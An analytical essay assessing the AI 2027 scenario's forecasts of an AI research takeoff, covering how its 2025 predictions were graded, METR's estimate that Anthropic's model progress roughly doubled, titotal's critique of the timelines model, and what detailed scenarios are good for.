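Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They treat inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Even when the methods improve quickly, companies have to reorganise their work, and in fields such as medicine mistakes are harmful enough that people are right to move slowly. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, fits this view. Nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

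Slow adoption would barely delay the steps from AC to SIAR, because these happen inside AI companies, which can start using a new model immediately. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

The step from SIAR to superintelligence is different because an AI that has to outdo people at virtually every intellectual task may need to learn from practice. *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, which goes back about twenty years. When Waymo rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, its idle cars gathered there at night and kept honking at one another. The development team seems not to have foreseen this and found out only by using many cars in a real city. AI 2027 leaves almost no time for such discoveries.

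Waiting for data could cause a similar delay. Chan and colleagues note that an AI can quickly test a change to an algorithm, but progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments. If superintelligence required practical experience in even one field where a trial took two years, the last step would take at least two years instead of two months, and a higher uplift in AI research wouldn't help. One counterargument is that an AI able to learn from very few examples would need fewer trials and could prepare for them in simulations. That is plausible for many office jobs, but less so for work that involves living cells or foreign governments.

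Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can go far beyond human ability in some tasks. For example, they expect that AI can't forecast political events much better than trained people, because much of what happens is unpredictable however intelligent the forecaster is. If research taste had a similar limit, AI might never get from SAR to SIAR. Even if the later milestones were still possible, an uplift that never rose above 25 would stretch AI 2027's takeoff to about five years.

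Choosing an experiment is a kind of forecast, so the comparison is fair. But researchers can repeat an experiment many times under controlled conditions, which they can't do with an election. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. This suggests that AI can surpass humans at least somewhat in the skill that matters most for takeoff, but it doesn't show whether AI can achieve the tenfold gain in taste that a SIAR would need.

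### If software progress stalls

If the obstacles are severe and algorithms stop improving soon after AI learns to code, AI could still get better as companies add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months.

Under the AI Futures Model's December 2025 medians, an AI with a median researcher's taste needs nearly 200 times as much effective compute to match the best researcher, and about 40,000 times as much again to become a SIAR. If algorithms stayed the same and training runs grew as fast as the world's stock of chips, the first step would take about four and a half years and the second nearly nine more. If training runs grew by only 50% a year, the steps would take 13 and 26 years. A takeoff lasting decades therefore requires hardware growth to slow as well as software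 progress to halt.

AI could speed up hardware progress. Better chip designs would probably have the earliest effect, because existing factories can make them. AI already helps to design chips, but a company still has to test each design, manufacture it and install the chips in data centres. Making many more chips would take longer, because it would require new factories and specialised machines. Robots could eventually help to build those factories and the power stations to supply them, but companies would first have to manufacture the robots in large numbers. Chan and colleagues say these manufacturing and construction cycles last years, but don't give separate figures for design, factories and robotics.

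Even a modest effect would add up. If AI made each doubling of computing power take 10% less time than the one before, starting from seven months, getting from a median researcher's taste to the best researcher's would take a little over three years instead of four and a half. The whole path to SIAR would take about five years instead of thirteen. The takeoff would look slow for a long time, because the first few doublings would hardly differ from the present trend. The later doublings might never become that fast, because AI can't shorten every part of building a factory at the same rate.

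Software and hardware feedback loops can also accelerate progress together when neither is enough alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, the strengths of the loops add up. One loop runs through better algorithms, and others run through the extra revenue that companies spend on chips and data. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the others added 0.5, the total would be 1.1, enough for progress to accelerate. But much of the acceleration would depend on the revenue-funded loops, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower.

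Those loops need money, electricity and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They also mention that AI investment could outgrow what the economy can pay for. Slow adoption would barely affect a takeoff driven by software, but it matters for these loops because if hospitals, law firms and factories take decades to find uses for AI, they won't provide the revenue to keep tripling the supply of chips every year.

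## How have the first steps compared with events up to late 2026?

AI 2027 begins in mid-2025, so its early predictions can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July 2026, with more data, they put it nearer 75%. In November, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. AI 2027 had been too fast by most measures, but it now looked too slow in predicting how much AI would speed up AI progress, the measure that matters most for takeoff.

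### How the scenario scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and the scenario has valuations of $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so growth that takes two months in the scenario took six, a pace of about a third.

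They then averaged the results by category and got figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the average over individual predictions a worse indicator, but the choice of average changes the score more than the data added between February and July did.

The accuracy of individual predictions varies widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The verdict on time horizons depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve displayed in AI 2027,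 which contained an error. The displayed curve is the fairer test because readers saw that one.

AI research uplift lagged much further behind the forecast. The blog Second Thoughts points out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the forecasters' own estimate, and that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it is weak evidence of how fast research is going. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall to having overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their estimate of uplift for the end of 2025 is now about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the scenario.

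They converted the 65% into dates by stretching the scenario's calendar. In AI 2027, takeoff runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, this moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Without that allowance, at 75% of the scenario's pace, coding automation would come in mid-2027 and superintelligence in late 2028.

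This stretching assumes that every step is late by the same factor. Most of the 2025 predictions concern benchmark scores, money and chips, which can grow quickly whether or not AI is speeding up research. The accuracy of these predictions is therefore weak evidence for the feedback that AI 2027 expects in 2027.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging. But it had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the improvement since February may come from leaving out a prediction that was far off. The largest error was now in the prediction about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen.

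The story was also only partly accurate. The early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. In the next chapter, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, but the AI Futures Project found no sign that this had happened. It also didn't think Anthropic or OpenAI deserved the security rating the story gives OpenBrain, since neither company was secure against its own AI agents. The scenario's six-month gap between the best American and Chinese models was close to the seven months measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

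### What the developers report

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

In a July note for METR, Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research eight times as much code implies. When code becomes easier to produce, researchers write more of it in place of other work, so their research grows less than their code does. Research would grow eightfold if it needed code in fixed proportion to everything else. In every economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. This result assumes that a line of code is worth as much in 2026 as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when a model can write long-winded code so easily. Others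 at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Claude had checked the mathematics, but no second person had.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research and development work is done by AI at various levels of automation. It reported in September that Claude had led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Even if they are right, the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

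Other companies have made claims without publishing a comparable measurement. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. therandomarchivist writes in *2027*, a post on a personal blog, that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". The same post says that OpenAI gave its model Astra 6.2 a "High" rating for AI self-improvement in November. These statements show what the companies expect, but they can't be converted into an uplift.

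### METR's estimate

METR had much better data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

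Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They reached this estimate even though METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. Improvements get harder to find, and progress depends partly on larger training runs, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably for overall progress to speed up.

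The estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the published confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the recent growth is only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

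Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure includes newer models and is therefore higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and their scores fit a faster underlying rate. From the public models alone, as Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could say that a single model, Mythos, had jumped ahead while the rate stayed the same. A single jump gives a company a few months' lead, whereas a faster rate adds to the lead every month. Three models from one company are still few data points for a new trend.

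METR is confident that training compute wasn't growing faster than before, which removes the most obvious rival explanation. Its guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration is much less certain, and applies only to October 2026, since METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR considered the employees' claim to be 12 times as productive very weak evidence, partly because it came from a quick Slack poll. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

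Better training methods could also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period, so they raised the old rate too. They can explain a further doubling only if Anthropic found much better ways to train them after October 2025.

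The AECI's concentration on tasks with checkable answers is a more serious problem. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's usual tasks. It estimates that the horizon on randomly chosen jobs inside AI companies is only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. The horizon would then be some 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked work as on a company's ordinary work. An index of checkable tasks could therefore rise quickly while AI improved much less at the parts of research that nobody can score.

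METR lists this among the reasons its estimate may be too high, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, the obstacles that could stretch takeoff over decades were not yet slowing Anthropic down. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its latest view. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge one of the findings that matter most for takeoff speed.

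### Does METR contradict Anthropic?

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

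The central figures are compatible. METR's estimate of "about twice" covers all causes. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. METR's estimate is also for October, two months after Anthropic's report, and Anthropic's published estimates had been rising too. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, gave a figure of at least 1.5.

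METR and Anthropic do disagree about what the public should have been told. METR said that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The criticism is fair, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is a poor summary of an estimate just below two whose plausible range extends above two.

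Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If that threshold means a doubling caused by AI, METR's central figures are below it, but the top of its range is well above it. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

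### From a faster pace to a SAR in 2027

Lifland and colleagues start from the figure of 1.7, which is subject to the uncertainty in METR's figures. If AI caused 80% of the extra progress, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would mean a speed-up due to AI of 1.24 times, and an overall speed-up of 3 times would mean one of 2.6. The overall figure of 1.4, from the index that includes all developers' models, would give about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so the lower part of METR's range would have surprised him little.

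The claim that Anthropic is five months ahead of AI 2027 depends on how one converts overall progress into research uplift, which is what the scenario reports. Uplift in AI 2027 is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March. The scenario attributes about half of progress to larger training runs. On that split, an overall pace of 1.7 requires an uplift of 2.4, which the scenario would pass around September 2026 if uplift rose by a constant percentage each month. Anthropic would then be roughly on schedule. A five-month lead requires AI 2027 to reach a pace of 1.7 only in March or April 2027, and for that, software would have to account for closer to a quarter of progress. The size of the lead is therefore uncertain, but with either conversion Anthropic's acceleration is well ahead of the 75% pace from the summer.

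Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 | Automation brings no further acceleration |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff don't exaggerate much |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The ratings are accurate, and automation brings no further acceleration |
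| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much automation there was a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | A software intelligence explosion takes place |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a pace of 1.7 | February 2027 | METR's estimates are right |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use data from the same company and several depend on METR's estimate. Davidson's model gives a date only for the case in which software progress keeps accelerating by itself, so the date isn't evidence that this will happen. Three of the methods are conservative in one respect, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

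The February 2027 date has the weakest support. The group's August forecasts gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, and a finding this unexpected should raise some doubt about the measurement as well as the model. As an invented example, suppose an investigation like METR's would point to 1.7 in 80% of cases where the true figure was that high, and in 10% of cases where it was lower. Starting from 4%, the finding would raise the probability of a true 1.7 to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues had other reasons to believe it, including Anthropic's own figures. But keeping only the runs that match 1.7 leaves out the possibility that METR's rough guess is too high.

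The runs that meet this condition are also unusually abrupt. When the group further required AI to have been speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted SAR came later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of those runs. The extrapolations to the second half of 2027 are more reasonable, but they still assume that AI will acquire the remaining research skills as steadily as its benchmark scores have risen.

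### How the forecasters' medians moved

The table keeps the milestones apart, since an automated coder (AC) is easier to reach than a superhuman coder (SC) or a SAR.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | SC | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 |
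| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Mid-2030 |
| July 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | End of 2028 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | SAR | About 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | Before 2030 (he gave 60% by January 2030) |
| November 2026 | Lifland | SAR | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Halstead and their co-authors | SAR | "Likely" in 2027 |

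The July figure comes from Rodriguez and Cox. From August onwards, the group's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. In November, the members gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

Lifland's forecast moved later during 2025 and then much earlier in 2026. The 2025 move was larger than the two years in the table, because the second date was for an easier milestone than the first. Between December and April, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians for AC both moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's April update gave new time-horizon data as one reason. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone makes his forecast about six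 months earlier. About a third of his shift may therefore come from requiring a shorter horizon rather than from faster progress.

The November change was even larger. Lifland's median for SAR moved by about three years in three months, and he and his colleagues named METR's report as the biggest reason. Mowshowitz found this odd, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and he asked whether people were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. His criticism could mean that the earlier forecasts were too slow or that the November change was an overreaction, and he seems to believe a little of both.

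### The reactions in November

Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but "not so far under". If nobody slowed down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people were now treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

Paul Christiano was more alarmed. Speaking in a personal capacity, although he sits on OpenAI's board, he saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him alongside Cotra, who said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year",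 but also that the debate urgently needs much more and much better evidence.

Mother Jones points out that these people belong to a small circle (Christiano and Cotra are married) and that even within it, most still expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months. It also quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who said METR's report "is missing too much". Other critics questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has since voluntarily offered six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but it could withdraw that access.

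Ramez Naam made the most specific case against the new forecasts by comparing them with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam concluded that the gap between forecasts and reality was widening every month. If so, better models were not yet producing the compounding gains in real research that a fast takeoff requires.

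This conflicts with Redwood Research's estimate, which showed a modest gap between METR's tasks and companies' internal ones and no rapid growth in it. Four months of data from OpenAI isn't enough to settle the matter. As models improve, staff may give them harder and vaguer jobs, which would hold down the measured horizon even if AI were helping much more. Naam also used little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't released anything as detailed, so he could be right about OpenAI while METR is right about Anthropic.

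Later in November, OpenAI published figures on how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved over time, and suggested that other companies do the same, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it could show whether the basic training process is improving faster without relying on benchmark tasks or staff opinions. It wouldn't show how good a model is at research.

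### Which milestones have been tested?

The evidence is strongest for progress toward an automated coder. At Anthropic, engineers merge several times as much code as before, and AI writes most of it. But outsiders can't tell whether the company would rather lose its AI or its human coders, and the surveys that might help answer this are the ones METR trusts least.

The evidence on progress toward a SAR is indirect. Halstead reported in August that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers, in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research. If the model also matched experts in ordinary research, the hardest part of the step from AC to SAR would be nearly complete. METR's account of Anthropic suggests that this was not yet the case in October, because AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions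 would soon matter more.

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when a computer can check the answer, a check that researchers don't have when they choose how to train the next model. Mowshowitz reported in late November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

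Events have not yet tested the later steps of AI 2027. The predicted rise in uplift from 25 to 250 requires an AI with far better research taste than any human. TED-AI and superintelligence also require skill in nearly every other intellectual field, which neither the AECI nor a count of merged code measures.

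## How far can a detailed scenario be trusted as a forecast?

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Each added event lowers the probability that the whole story will come true, but also makes the story easier to imagine and therefore more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, even though an invasion was only one possible cause of a suspension.

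Adding steps to a scenario lowers the chance that all of them happen. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Steps in an AI scenario are rarely independent. In a hypothetical case, AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate, and each of ten steps has a 98% chance of happening if it's easy and a 62% chance if it's hard. Each step therefore has an 80% chance overall. If the steps were independent, the chance of all ten happening would be about 11%. In this case it is about 41%, because all ten have about an 82% chance of happening if AI research is easy to automate.

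This correction applies only if the forecaster estimated each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, with each period following from the last. The probability of the fifth step in such a scenario normally means its probability given that the first four happened, so it already includes any connection between them. If each of ten steps has an 80% probability on this basis, the whole scenario has an 11% probability, however closely the steps are related.

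A forecast of takeoff speed can be right even if other parts of the scenario are wrong. OpenBrain could get from a superhuman coder (SC) to superintelligence in a year even if China never stole Agent-2. The one-year figure depends mainly on AI quickly learning research taste and on better taste continuing to speed up research. If each had a 50% chance, the chance of both would be 25% if they were independent and up to 50% if they were positively correlated.

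A scenario that always follows the most likely path is also unrealistic, because it has too few surprises. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 probably still had too few. Adding more would have made the scenario more realistic as a whole, but critics could have attacked each one as improbable.

### The most likely year and the median

The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but their medians, the years by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, were later. Many readers mistook 2027 for the median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning roughly TED-AI) at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031. By January 2026, these had moved to December 2030 and January 2035.

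The Guardian, The Independent and other newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the group's old most likely year, 2027, with the output of its new model. They also attributed the new figure to Kokotajlo, although the model's website was using Lifland's settings. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's new median gives a delay of about eight years, but his median had moved by only three and a half years and Kokotajlo's by two and a half. Lifland said on AXRP that the most likely year had moved even less, to 2028 or 2029.

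The website added to the confusion by showing one run of the model with every input at its median. That run can give a different date from the median of thousands of runs with varying inputs. The AI Futures Project admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The year in the scenario's title probably added to the confusion too.

### titotal's critique

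In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the timelines model behind AI 2027. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised titotal for the critique's detail and for giving Lifland and his colleagues a chance to respond before publication.

titotal's main target was the growth curve. In the simpler version of the model, AI's 80% time horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes four and a half months to double. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

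4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of its starting length, even if today's AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds.

The table shows how much depends on the 10%. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The table's figures come from putting these thresholds, in working hours, into the curve and ignoring any speed-up from AI research.

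| Reduction in each doubling time | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Lifland's threshold takes more than two years longer to reach than Jurkovic's if the doubling time stays constant, but only eight months longer if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Choosing the faster curve also halves the wait for a ten-year horizon and makes a large disagreement about superhuman coders seem unimportant. The original model treated the 10% as exact, although Lifland said on AXRP that they had chosen it because it seemed roughly reasonable.

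Past data can't show which growth curve is right. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 measurements of AI time horizons, and both matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it would reproduce the past. It had AI research uplift falling below 1 in earlier years, which would mean that AI had been slowing researchers down.

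The last major objection was that much of what looked like data analysis was judgement. In the more complex version of the model, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human score. But the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves, and Jurkovic's were much earlier than the curve implied.

### What the forecasters conceded

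AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces the impossible uplift values to a bug. The code was meant to multiply only the part of uplift above 1 by equal factors, but it multiplied the whole value. Halfway between uplifts of 1.1 and 8.5, it gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median date of a superhuman coder nine months later and made the faster-than-exponential curve fit the past much better. The group says the better fit was partly luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

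The bug was one of the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, identified. Correcting them moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. A 30% chance is still high enough to take seriously. But errors that move a median by more than two years suggest that the published ranges were too narrow, since they covered uncertainty about the inputs but not mistakes in the model.

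The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that it should have explained its adjustments to the RE-Bench dates more clearly. It said it had not misrepresented them, because the write-up had listed the forecasters' own dates and some of their reasons.

The group stood by the growth curve, and now thinks that 45% was too low a probability for faster-than-exponential growth. One of its arguments is a thought experiment about a human coder who works 100 times as fast as usual, and so can make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary coder takes to do it once. Even if each attempt has only a 2% chance of success, at least one will succeed 87% of the time, provided the attempts are independent and the coder can recognise a success. Such a coder could therefore meet an 80% success threshold on tasks of any length, and a superintelligent AI should do at least as well.

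This is a good reason to expect the horizon to become infinite eventually, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. Lifland's estimates suggest that most of the bending comes late. He compared the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks, and his answers implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. His answers implied 30% when he compared jumps of weeks with jumps of years. The newer model still uses a single figure throughout, with a median of 8%, because he found no better curve that was equally simple. titotal was therefore right to question the shape of the curve, even if some acceleration is likely.

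The AI Futures Project has a better answer to the 15-nanosecond example. The group assumes that doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, but the example changes only the starting horizon.

### One parameter, 21 years

Kwa pointed out that in the newer AI Futures Model, changing how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last can by itself move the arrival of an automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter well, because researchers haven't defined time horizons precisely enough.

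The value chosen for the parameter largely determines the forecast, and running thousands of simulations doesn't help without good evidence about which values are plausible. This doesn't mean that 2028 and 2049 are equally likely.

Kwa's simpler model for METR does not use time horizons, and no single parameter shifts its forecast nearly as much. Lifland and colleagues made their own model less dependent on the parameter in August 2026, when they began to rely mainly on coding uplift.

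### Which objections apply to takeoff?

AI 2027's takeoff forecast starts once a superhuman coder exists, so the dispute about time horizons affects it only indirectly. If early milestones tend to go with a fast takeoff, a later date for the superhuman coder is a reason to expect a somewhat slower takeoff.

The bug has little effect on the length of the takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied the whole of uplift by equal factors when they calculated the steps to superintelligence, but applying the corrected method to their figures lengthens the takeoff by only about four days. The two methods give very different results when uplift is close to 1 but nearly the same results once uplift has reached 5.

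The objection about judgement applies more strongly to the takeoff forecast. titotal could compare the timelines model's curve with six years of measurements, but nobody can do the same for an AI with ten times the best human's research taste, or for the estimated 95 years humans alone would need to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. The takeoff forecast also treats every uplift as exact, as the original timelines model did with its 10% figure. In the newer model, past software progress provides a basis for estimating how quickly ideas get harder to find, but there is no comparable record of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

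### What scenarios do well

titotal concluded that people shouldn't base important decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or a good record against real data. The AI Futures Project replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and that people can't avoid making assumptions about AI. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays most of the cost now and gets most of the benefit over the following decades. Ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming that it won't change legal work very soon.

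*The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, praises the technical critique but finds its philosophical conclusions overconfident. That seems right, since a poor model can still be useful if people know how poor it is, although a precise date and a polished graph make that harder to remember. titotal's advice to choose plans that would work in many futures is also sound. The AI Futures Project agrees, and adds that those futures should include ones in which AGI arrives early.

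Scenarios are better at exposing missing steps than at giving dates. Having to describe each month makes it harder to write that AI "takes over research" without explaining how it learns to choose experiments. The AI 2027 team's failure to write a realistic ending with plenty of time to make AI safe also showed how much would have to change politically for that to happen.

A scenario also makes claims that others can check. People could grade AI 2027 because it gave figures for revenue, benchmark scores and uplift, and titotal could find the bug because the group had published its code. Vaguer forecasts are harder to criticise in this way, but that doesn't make them more accurate.

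Scenarios can also help test policies. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare theirs to American war games about Taiwan, which can reveal a shortage of missiles even if no war follows the same course. Lifland said on AXRP that planning the scenario that became AI 2040 forced the group to work out what rules an international agreement would need and how each country might respond.

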